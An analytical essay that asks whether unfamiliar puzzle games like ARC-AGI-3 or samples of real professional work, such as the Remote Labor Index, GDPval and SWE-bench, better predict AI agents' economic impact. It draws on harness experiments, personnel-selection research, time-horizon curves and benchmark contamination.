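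Claude Fable 5 was the best agent on RLI's freelance projects. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, it had no published ARC-AGI-3 score when Astra came out, so nobody could check whether it also led on unfamiliar games.

### One model with two kinds of memory

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. The Standard harness carries forward the model's visible replies, including any notes it writes, but discards its private reasoning, the text a model generates before it replies. Astra made good use of the notes. In one game it recorded the lengths of the moving parts, the coordinates of the controls and the order in which to use them, in its own shorthand.

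The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer provides. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction"). ARC Prize tested both harnesses at each of Astra's reasoning effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
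| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison. ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, so noise may explain small differences between rows, but the gap between the columns is much too large for that.

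Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The best run in the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. An agent can therefore use fewer actions than people while costing more than 20 times as much, and the score doesn't account for that cost.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move, with less and less of its history to go on. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public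 games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

In a response included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

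OpenAI's 38.3% still can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, because the two scores come from different games. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the reserved ones. ARC Prize describes the private games as significantly more difficult in its paper, but describes the public ones as harder in its testing policy. In September, many reports made a similar mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had run in different harnesses.

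The Standard harness also gives the model a memory, though a poor one, so 62.7% can't be read as the model's ability and the remaining 37 points as the harness's contribution. A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly. A common interface also affects models differently. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so removing it may hurt them more than it hurts a model that relies on visible notes.

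The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with earlier models, since most of their scores come from the same kind of interface. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what customers can do with Astra, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

### The hand-built harness

ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human ingenuity that goes into a harness. As evidence, it cites a test in which researchers it hired built harnesses around three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but 0% on another game, BP35. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

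According to the paper, neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had worked with. The test therefore shows that the harness helped in one unfamiliar game and failed in another. BP35 is also harder for people. Only 2 of 14 human testers solved it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The Decoder nevertheless described TR87 as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize concluded that success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to others.

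Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness, so it could read the grid and use the controls, and its 0% without the harness must have had another cause. Memory is a likely cause, given what OpenAI found later. The harness let the model write programs to search its own past moves.

The more recent *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, reports that Opus 5 completed every level in the company's general-purpose harness. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it almost certainly comes from the public games, because ARC Prize doesn't release the other 110 for general research, as *Schema* (2026) notes. A high score on the public games is weak evidence by itself. To show this, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

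### Disputes over the scoring

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark claiming that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. The two numbers measure different things, since the human figure means that at least two people solved each game, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. That is well above any model's score at the time, but the gap is smaller than in the launch claim.

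The commenter momom2 called the launch claim "basically p-hacking" (*momom2's shortform*), meaning that ARC Prize had picked a measure to produce the result it wanted. Critics had a good argument against the original baseline, which was the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize replaced it with the median in April, explaining that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best possible result out of reach, so a very fast baseline rewarded luck. This change and the higher limit on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the old rules were not the main reason that models did badly.

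The new baseline is still demanding because it is a median that counts only people who completed the level. For a game that 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from two unusually capable players.

The other main complaint is about squaring. ARC Prize replies that without it, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which would blur the difference between good and wasteful play. It also wanted to discourage brute force. A small neural network won a preview competition in 2025 by learning which actions changed the picture and then searching for a winning sequence. It scored 12.58%, far more than any leading language model scored on the finished benchmark in March.

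Those March scores were low mainly because the models failed to complete levels. Squaring lowered the scores further, but ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human count, so squaring can reduce the score for a completed level by a factor of five at most. Without it, Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than 2.5% instead of 0.50%.

momom2 also objected that the score conceals play better than a human's. This is correct, because no game score can exceed 100%. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score was 98.6%, and it would have been about the same if Astra had only just beaten the baseline. ARC Prize had to publish the action counts separately to show the difference.

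ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games. The exact penalty therefore matters less for the newest models than it did for the brute-force searchers. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) questions more generally whether human-like efficiency shows good reasoning. An agent can match the human count without understanding the game in the same way.

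### What other games reward

A commercial game usually rewards getting to the end, however many moves it takes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, and Strands Agents reports the same of Claude Fable 5. Yet Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests used different harnesses, and they also differed in how much a model could learn from other players. FireRed came out in 2004, and the web is full of advice on how to beat it, so a model can draw on its training data as well as on what it sees.

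Newer games reduce this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the first Slay the Spire was already popular, and knowing it helps with the sequel. Most such runs are single demonstrations, which show that a model can win once but don't give a success rate.

BALROG, an academic benchmark, turns existing games into a more standardized test. The games range from simple grid worlds to NetHack, a very difficult game that generates a new dungeon for each run. Agents get partial credit for how far they progress, so the scoring rewards survival and planning over many steps and can distinguish between two agents even if neither comes close to winning.

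Kaggle Game Arena, a platform run by Google's data-science subsidiary Kaggle, has models play one another at games such as chess and rewards them for beating the other entrants. Scores can't saturate in the usual way, because the opponents improve too. But a rating based only on games between models ranks them without measuring their absolute level, and a model can drop in the ranking without playing any worse. RLI's Elo scale avoids this by including human professionals.

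Social games such as Werewolf add conversation. Some players have secret roles, and everyone argues about whom to eliminate. An agent does well by persuading others, hiding its own role and noticing when someone is lying, none of which matters in ARC-AGI-3. Its result also depends on the other players. A weak agent can win because its teammates are good, so the designers need many games with different line-ups before they can learn much about any one model from its win rate.

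## Why would a sample of real work be the better predictor?

Open Philanthropy asked for tasks from actual professions because it saw no clear way to translate game scores into real-world impact. The argument for preferring such tasks has four steps:

1. A test predicts an outcome best when it resembles that outcome.
2. Professional tasks resemble economic impact more than games do.
3. Scores on professional tasks come in units that people can interpret, such as hours, dollars or accepted projects.
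4. Scores on professional tasks therefore predict economic impact better than scores in games do.

The evidence that a sample of real work is the better predictor comes mostly from research on hiring, where employers have long had to choose between testing people on tasks from the job and testing their general ability.

### Signs and samples

A garage hiring a mechanic can ask applicants to repair an engine or give them a reasoning test. In 1968, the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell called these two approaches samples and signs. The repair is a sample of the behaviour the garage wants to predict. The reasoning score is a sign, an indirect indicator of a trait the garage believes a good mechanic needs. A sign can fail if the test doesn't measure the trait or if the trait doesn't matter much in the job. An RLI project is a sample of freelance work, while an ARC-AGI-3 game is at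 best a sign of the ability to do it.

Psychologists compare hiring tests by their validity coefficient, which is the correlation between test scores and job performance (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research and put work samples at 0.54 and general mental ability at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered these estimates to 0.33 and 0.31. The table also includes updates from a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

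| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 revision | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same job-related questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | – |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | – |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | – |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Assessment centre (simulated exercises, mostly for managers) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The old figure for cognitive ability was too high because of a statistical correction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores differ little, which weakens the correlation with performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired on some other basis. Their scores covered nearly the full range, so there was little to correct. The figure for work samples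 fell mainly because newer studies replaced an old review.

The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth dispute the revision, arguing that the range of scores can be narrow among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but only if the employer was very selective and its original hiring method correlated very strongly with the test. They think few of the studies meet both conditions.

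A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between work samples and cognitive ability is too small to support the premise that tests resembling the job predict performance better, especially since results vary between settings. The middle 80% of validities runs from 0.21 to 0.45 for work samples and from 0.13 to 0.49 for cognitive ability. Later evidence is more favourable to the premise. An analysis of 113 studies from this century found a validity of only 0.23 for cognitive ability, and the five best predictors on the updated list are all specific to the job. A work sample with a validity of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in job performance, compared with 5% for a cognitive ability test with a validity of 0.23.

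Even so, a test that more closely resembles the job doesn't always predict performance better. Repairing an engine is closer to a mechanic's job than answering questions about engines, yet job knowledge tests and structured interviews both have higher average validity than work samples. Cognitive ability is still the best available predictor of success in jobs that require long training, where applicants can't yet do a sample of the work.

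### Why a model is a strange job applicant

Success on one project tells us much less about a language model's other abilities than about a person's, because a model's abilities are uneven. When a mechanic repairs one engine well, the garage can reasonably assume that she can do many related things it didn't test, such as reading a manual or explaining the fault to a customer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on RLI couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music, but needed only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

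Supporters of work-task benchmarks can reply that unevenness is a bigger problem for games. If success at one accounting task is weak evidence of success at the next, success at a puzzle should be even weaker evidence.

However, Zhu found that benchmark scores correlate more closely than the unevenness might suggest. Across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. The models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the main underlying factor. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any hard benchmark will give a fair idea of which model is stronger. But because of the unevenness, this ranking doesn't show an employer whether the strongest model can do a particular job.

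Developers can also train a model for the test. Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through practice more easily than they can raise their cognitive ability. This is usually harmless in hiring, since a person who practises repairing engines becomes a better mechanic. But if developers train a model on thousands of tasks in a benchmark's format, and those tasks have clearer instructions and tidier files than the real job, the score may rise faster than the model's usefulness. Games have the same weakness, as ARC Prize found with its earlier puzzles, so this objection lowers confidence in work-task scores but doesn't show that games predict better.

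People may also try harder on a test than they do at work. Sackett and colleagues distinguish between maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest for a short time, and typical performance over months of work. In US Army research in the 1980s, for example, soldiers repaired a broken radio while a trained observer recorded each step, and most presumably did their best. Models don't get bored, but the people running them can choose how much to spend. A company that gives its agents less time and money than Fable 5 had on RLI may get worse results than the benchmark predicts.

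### Which work do the benchmarks cover?

Professional tasks may resemble the economy more than puzzles do, but benchmarks cover only some kinds of professional work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of what workers do. A language model matched each of 10,288 sampled tasks to fields of work and skills. In a manual check, annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

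Programming dominates the benchmarks. A chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* shows 8,622 matches for computer and mathematical work. That is about 45% of the study's 19,179 matches, but the field employs 7.6% of US workers. Management gets 1.4% of the matches, although 88% of its work is digital. Legal work gets 0.3%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%, although about 70% of the work in each is digital.

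More than half of the matches are outside computing, so The Decoder's headline that benchmarks ignore 92% of the US labour market overstates the problem. But those matches are spread thinly over many fields, and a few tasks can't represent a whole profession.

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. Many interpersonal skills are almost absent, and some, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have no benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues say the imbalance arises because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check.

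Wang and colleagues also analysed records of agents at work and found that the agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to coordinate with others, even on fairly simple tasks. An average score that mostly leaves out coordination therefore probably overstates how much of a typical job an agent can do.

Artificial environments sometimes cover the missing skills better. Sotopia, in which language models act out social situations, covers 46.3% of the skills in Wang and colleagues' classification, and only three of the 43 benchmarks cover more. SWE-bench covers only 17.1%, although its tasks come from real software projects. A simulation can therefore resemble a manager's job in ways that a real programming task doesn't. But this measure counts a skill as covered if even one task involves it, so it doesn't show that Sotopia tests negotiation or persuasion well.

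Designers of work-task benchmarks can fix much of this by choosing different tasks. GDPval chose occupations by their economic importance, and it has the broadest coverage of any benchmark in the study. Agents' Last Exam chose its fields using the government's classification of occupations. The study provides little evidence about RLI because it includes only nine of that benchmark's 240 projects. Designers of puzzle games deliberately leave out professional knowledge, so they can't make the same fix without turning the games into a different kind of test.

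The focus on programming also matters less for short-term forecasts. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by The Decoder, software development accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public interface. Current benchmarks therefore match how agents are used now much better than they match employment as a whole. They are a weaker guide to what will happen when agents spread to management or law. The match may be partly circular, because benchmarks are, according to Wang and colleagues, a main influence on which tasks developers train agents to do.

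### Scores that sound alike

Most people can picture an agent completing 38 of 240 freelance projects more easily than they can interpret a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. But two scores in the same familiar unit can give very different impressions of what AI can do.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of responses that 41 language models wrote for more than 6,000 kinds of work task. People with experience of the job rated each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A rating of 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. By the third quarter of 2025, leading models produced usable responses for over 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Soon afterwards, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in RLI.

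Both figures measure the share of professional tasks on which AI produces acceptable work. The gap is so large partly because Mertens and colleagues counted work that met only the minimum requirements, while RLI required work at least as good as a professional's. But when Mertens and colleagues required the quality of an average worker, the success rate across all their models and tasks fell only from 60% to 49.7%.

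The choice of tasks probably matters more. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks with a substantial text component, and only those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. RLI has a larger share of video, 3D and audio projects, which typically take much longer. A reader who saw only one of these percentages could easily misjudge how much office work AI can do.

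The dollar figures on RLI record what human professionals charged. If agents could do the same projects for a few dollars each, competition would probably push the price down, and clients would gain much of the benefit. The dollar value of the projects agents complete therefore measures how much paid human work they can match, not how much revenue they will earn or how much they will add to GDP.

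### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities, measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

To calculate an agent's 50% horizon, researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks or estimate how long they would need. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. Mertens and colleagues model the probability of success as 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β log₁₀T))), where T is the human time, α sets the height of the curve and β its slope. When β is negative, the agent succeeds less often on longer tasks. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the probability of success is 50%. This happens when α + β log₁₀T equals zero, so T = 10^(−α/β).

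This works well when success falls steeply as tasks get longer, as METR's researchers found it does on programming and research tasks. One explanation is that longer tasks have more steps that depend on one another. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

The method doesn't work on RLI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The curve never falls through 50%, so there is no meaningful horizon. Even Fable 5 passed only 38 projects, which leaves few successes in each group, so a modest decline could go unnoticed, though one as steep as the decline in programming would be harder to miss.

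Mertens and colleagues, who had a much larger set of ratings, found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. In about half of the job families, they found no statistically significant decline. The table compares their overall curve (α = 1.02, β = −0.27, T in minutes) with a steep curve for an invented agent.

| | Invented agent with a steep curve | Mertens and colleagues' overall curve |
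|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-minute tasks | 88% | 69% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 63% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 12% | 57% |
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | About 100 hours |
| 80% time horizon | About 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |

The two horizons give a sensible picture of what the invented agent can do, but they are nearly useless for the flatter curve, where the success rate is between about 55% and 70% for most of the tasks. That curve gives one horizon of 100 hours, which suggests an agent that can work alone for weeks, and another of 3 seconds, which suggests one that can't be trusted with anything. The 3-second figure also lies far outside the data.

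Measuring progress in hours also exaggerates it when the curve is flat. Doubling the length of a task lowers the predicted success rate by only about 2 points, so a model that improves by 2 points at every task length doubles its horizon, the task length it can handle at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, which describes the same improvement as their estimate that success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

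The slope also matters for forecasting. If the curve is steep, a better model can suddenly do tasks of a length that earlier models almost always failed, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, success rises gradually on tasks of every length, like a tide. They project that leading models will produce minimally acceptable work on 88% to 97% of the tasks in their study by 2030, but only if progress continues at its recent pace, which they regard as a fast scenario. Someone who applied METR's steep curve to office work in general would expect more sudden changes than this evidence supports.

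Wang and colleagues raise another objection to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which is that a slow worker makes the task look harder. They prefer to count the distinct steps in the work, and found that agents' success in software engineering fell sharply as the number of steps rose. Step counts may explain some failures better than hours do, but "a nine-step task" means much less to an employer than "a day's work".

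The case for interpretable scores holds despite the problems with time horizons. The Center for AI Safety reports the share of projects that agents complete, which a company could compare directly with results from its own freelancers. ARC-AGI-3's squared efficiency score has no equivalent in a company's records. Familiar units make a work-task score easier to check against reality, though the score may still be wrong.

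### From resemblance to prediction

Even a benchmark that covers the right work and gives a clear score may predict economic impact badly, because impact depends on more than what agents can do. Sun and colleagues argue that AI's strong benchmark results have not led to much economically meaningful use in many professions, and that this gap is largely an evaluation problem because widely used benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on real, valuable work. Poor results on realistic tasks could explain why companies don't use agents that score well on other benchmarks. But companies may also hold back because of cost, legal liability or habit, which a more realistic test wouldn't measure.

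Some direct evidence supports the resemblance argument. Wan and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhu describes, built benchmarks for particular occupations and found that in most comparisons these predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. However, the study covered only ten models, and the outcome it predicted was another benchmark. Zhu's own analysis can't show whether work benchmarks predict better than games, since none of its twelve benchmarks was a game.

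*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that no single agent benchmark covers more than four or five of the dimensions that matter in deployment. It proposes ranking agent set-ups by predictive validity instead of average score. Predictive validity is defined as the correlation between how set-ups rank on the tasks in a test and how they rank on tasks outside it. If the outside tasks came from real companies, researchers could calculate this correlation for both RLI and ARC-AGI-3 and see which benchmark better identifies the more useful agent.

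## What advantages do games have over work tasks as tests?

An unfamiliar game can show whether a model learns quickly, while a model may score highly on a work task only because its developer prepared it well. Games are also easier to mark, and designers can invent new ones that have no solutions online. But running agents on games isn't necessarily cheaper, and developers can train models for puzzles just as they can for paid work.

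### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet made the main theoretical argument for unfamiliar games in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers at the time usually compared AI with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet objected that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data, he argued, a developer can train a system to any level of skill at a task, and the result shows little about how the system would handle other tasks. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

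Suppose two pianists play the same piece equally well, but one learned it in an afternoon and the other practised for three years. To find out who learns faster, a listener would have to give both a piece they had never seen.

A game that is new to every player has an advantage over work tasks because a model can't have practised it. A model that designs a good logo may have learned from thousands of logos and tutorials, and an evaluator can't tell how much of its success comes from that practice. Chess and Go have the same problem, since a program can practise them too. In ARC-AGI-3, everyone starts without the rules, so a player's action count includes the actions taken to discover them.

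Chollet's argument is about intelligence, however, not the economy. ARC Prize calls the automation of most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Anyone who wants to forecast economic impact from games must also assume that agents' contribution depends mainly on how well they learn on the job, rather than on how much skill developers can afford to train into them beforehand.

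### Is paid work familiar or new?

One objection is that much paid work is familiar. A bookkeeper may handle the same kinds of invoice for years, and an employer doesn't care how efficiently an agent learned to process them.

ARC Prize's own researchers partly concede this. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that current AI systems can reliably automate a field if the training data covers it well and there is a dependable way to check the answers. Neither condition requires a model to learn as efficiently as a person. The researchers expect automation to spread according to how much society is willing to spend on data, computing and skilled labour.

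Paying to prepare an agent for a specific task is harder to justify when the task is rare. Suppose it costs $1 million to prepare an agent for one type of insurance claim. If insurers process a million such claims a year, the preparation costs $1 per claim in the first year. If only one office uses the procedure, 200 times a year, it costs $5,000 per use over the same period. An agent that could learn the procedure from a short manual and a few examples would be worth using in both cases. Efficient learning therefore matters most for rare tasks and for procedures specific to one firm.

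Supporters of games can also reply that even routine jobs keep producing new situations. A supplier changes its forms, or a customer makes a request nobody has made before. If an agent handles 95% of cases well but can't recognise the other 5%, someone may have to check every case.

This is a good reply, but it supports tests of adaptation at work more than puzzles. An accountant uses a lot of old knowledge to understand a new tax form, but ARC-AGI-3 deliberately removes language and professional knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that the whole ARC series may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

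ARC Prize offers some evidence that scores on its puzzles predicted economic change. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while developers made language models larger, then rose when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Commercially successful coding agents followed. The scores therefore seem to have reflected an important advance that larger models alone had not produced. But this is the benchmark makers' retrospective account of one episode. The paper also attributes the success of coding agents to plentiful training data and checkable answers, neither of which the puzzles measure.

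### Marking, cost and private tasks

The practical advantages of games are easier to establish, though cost is not clearly one of them.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | RLI | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | By the game program | About 137 hours of human evaluation per agent | About 2,000 hours of expert time per model |
| Cost of running the agent | $17,332 to $48,090 for GPT-6 Astra on 55 games | Capped at $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5 | – |
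| Unpublished tasks | 110 of 135 | 230 of 240 | 1,100 of 1,320 |
| Human comparison | About ten first-time players per game | One professional's version of each project | One expert's version of each task |
| Partial credit | Levels completed and actions used | Elo ratings from paired comparisons | None in the win-or-tie rate |

The costs for Astra come from ARC Prize and cover the four highest reasoning settings in both harnesses. The caps for RLI are calculated from the Center for AI Safety's budgets of $50 and $150 per project. At $45 an hour, roughly the rate implied by OpenAI's estimates of what GDPval tasks are worth, human evaluation would add about $6,000 to an RLI run, and the total would still be in the same range as ARC-AGI-3. Grading GDPval at that rate would cost about $90,000, and experienced professionals may well charge more.

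The main saving from using games as tests is human time, because the game program does the scoring, while RLI still needs human evaluators. Games can be expensive to run because the model has to reason again at every move. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves when it reasoned longer.

New games aren't necessarily cheap to make either. ARC Prize set up its own game studio, where each developer typically had three or four games in progress. Coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. The studio also tested games with up to a million random moves to make sure nobody could win the later levels by accident. But RLI could buy finished projects cheaply from freelancers, although it still had to sort and clean them.

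The main advantage of an invented game is that its solution has never existed anywhere else. A finished freelance project may already be on the client's website. RLI blocks agents from the sites where its developers know a project has appeared, but Brand and Burnham note that an archive or another site may hold a copy. Work benchmarks can also keep their tasks secret, as the table shows, but APEX-Agents published all 480 of its tasks.

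Games also make it easier to measure how well people perform. Any member of the public can try an ARC-AGI-3 game, and a session takes about 20 minutes at most, so ARC Prize can compare an agent with several players. RLI has only one professional's version of each project. Nobody knows how often a second professional would match the first, so a score of 100% is not necessarily the human level. Brand and Burnham similarly say that some of the human work in GDPval may leave little room for improvement.

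Long tasks are more informative when a program records every step. One RLI project asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The project took the freelancer 60 hours, but it adds only one pass or failure to the automation rate. A game can produce hundreds of recorded moves, and ARC Prize can see that an agent played the first three levels well and got stuck on the fourth. Designers of work tasks can add checkpoints, as TheAgentCompany does, but they have to decide for each task what counts as progress.

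### How SWE-bench decayed

Tasks taken from real work also become outdated as tests. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from the history of public software projects, so the original fixes were often online before the tasks were used as a test. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after trying to fix problems with the original benchmark, and it became a standard measure of progress in programming.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. This mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

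According to The Decoder's report on the audit, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed only these tasks would score about 84%.

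Contamination makes the faulty tests more misleading. A correct repair may fail such a test because the test checks for a detail that isn't in the task description. A model trained on the original repair may reproduce that detail and pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect memorization rather than programming ability.

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI, which also audited this benchmark, reported the rise. Its auditors used an automated pipeline to search the task data and the records of models' failed attempts for likely faults.

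Audits matter more as scores rise. A model that scores 23.3% fails about 561 tasks, so a few dozen faulty ones make little difference. A model that scores 80.3% fails only about 144, and the same faulty tasks could account for a large share of those failures. Scores may then stop rising even if models keep improving.

Work tasks can also break when the world around them changes, which isn't a problem for a self-contained game. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks that depended on pages that no longer loaded, and they expect the number to grow.

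### Training towards the test

Besides accidental contamination, developers deliberately train models on tasks that resemble professional work. They build training environments, each with a task, the tools to do it and an automatic check of the result. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour passes the check. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the programming environments used to train today's coding agents as an example of how expensive this is.

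Language models can now generate some of these environments. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such projects, including WebWorld, a simulator of the open web trained on more than a million interactions. An agent can practise on it instead of on live websites.

Such training can raise a score faster than it raises usefulness, because the practice tasks are tidy and the automatic check may be easier to satisfy than a client. But if the environments are close enough to the job, the training should raise both.

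Suppose that training raises an agent's score on an invoice-processing benchmark from 40% to 70%. A researcher then tests the agent at several firms whose invoices it has never seen. If its success rate there has risen from 30% to 55%, the agent has learned a useful skill, but if the rate has only reached 33%, it has mostly learned the benchmark's format. The benchmark score is 70% in both cases, so the researcher needs the results from the firms to distinguish them.

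Skill gained through extensive practice is therefore not a problem in itself for a forecast of economic impact. A model that has practised on a million invoices may show little intelligence in Chollet's sense and still replace a good deal of paid work. This weakens the case for games, because skill gained by practising on puzzles may have no economic value.

### The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

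The history of the earlier ARC benchmarks suggests that developers can prepare AI systems to do well on puzzles too. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. Every task follows a different rule, which was supposed to make preparation useless.

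| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Brute-force search for a program that fits the examples | About 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition entry that trained further on each test puzzle | 53.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2026 | Ensemble of three leading models | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Winning competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
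| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness from the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2026 | Ensemble of three leading models | 72.9% | $38.90 |

The ensemble's results come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. The competition entries and the commercial models ran on different hidden tasks and with very different budgets, so the table doesn't show a precise rate of progress. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 31% at $0.81 per task without Poetiq's harness.

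ARC Prize kept its test puzzles secret, but they were similar in kind to the public ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, until few of the secret ones differed much from ones the model had practised. The team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles of this kind, using 103,000 of them.

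Chollet and colleagues believe leading commercial models have overfitted to both benchmarks, accidentally or intentionally. Their evidence is Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour numbering. They say they can't measure how much the overfitting helped, and they think much of the progress reflects a real improvement in reasoning.

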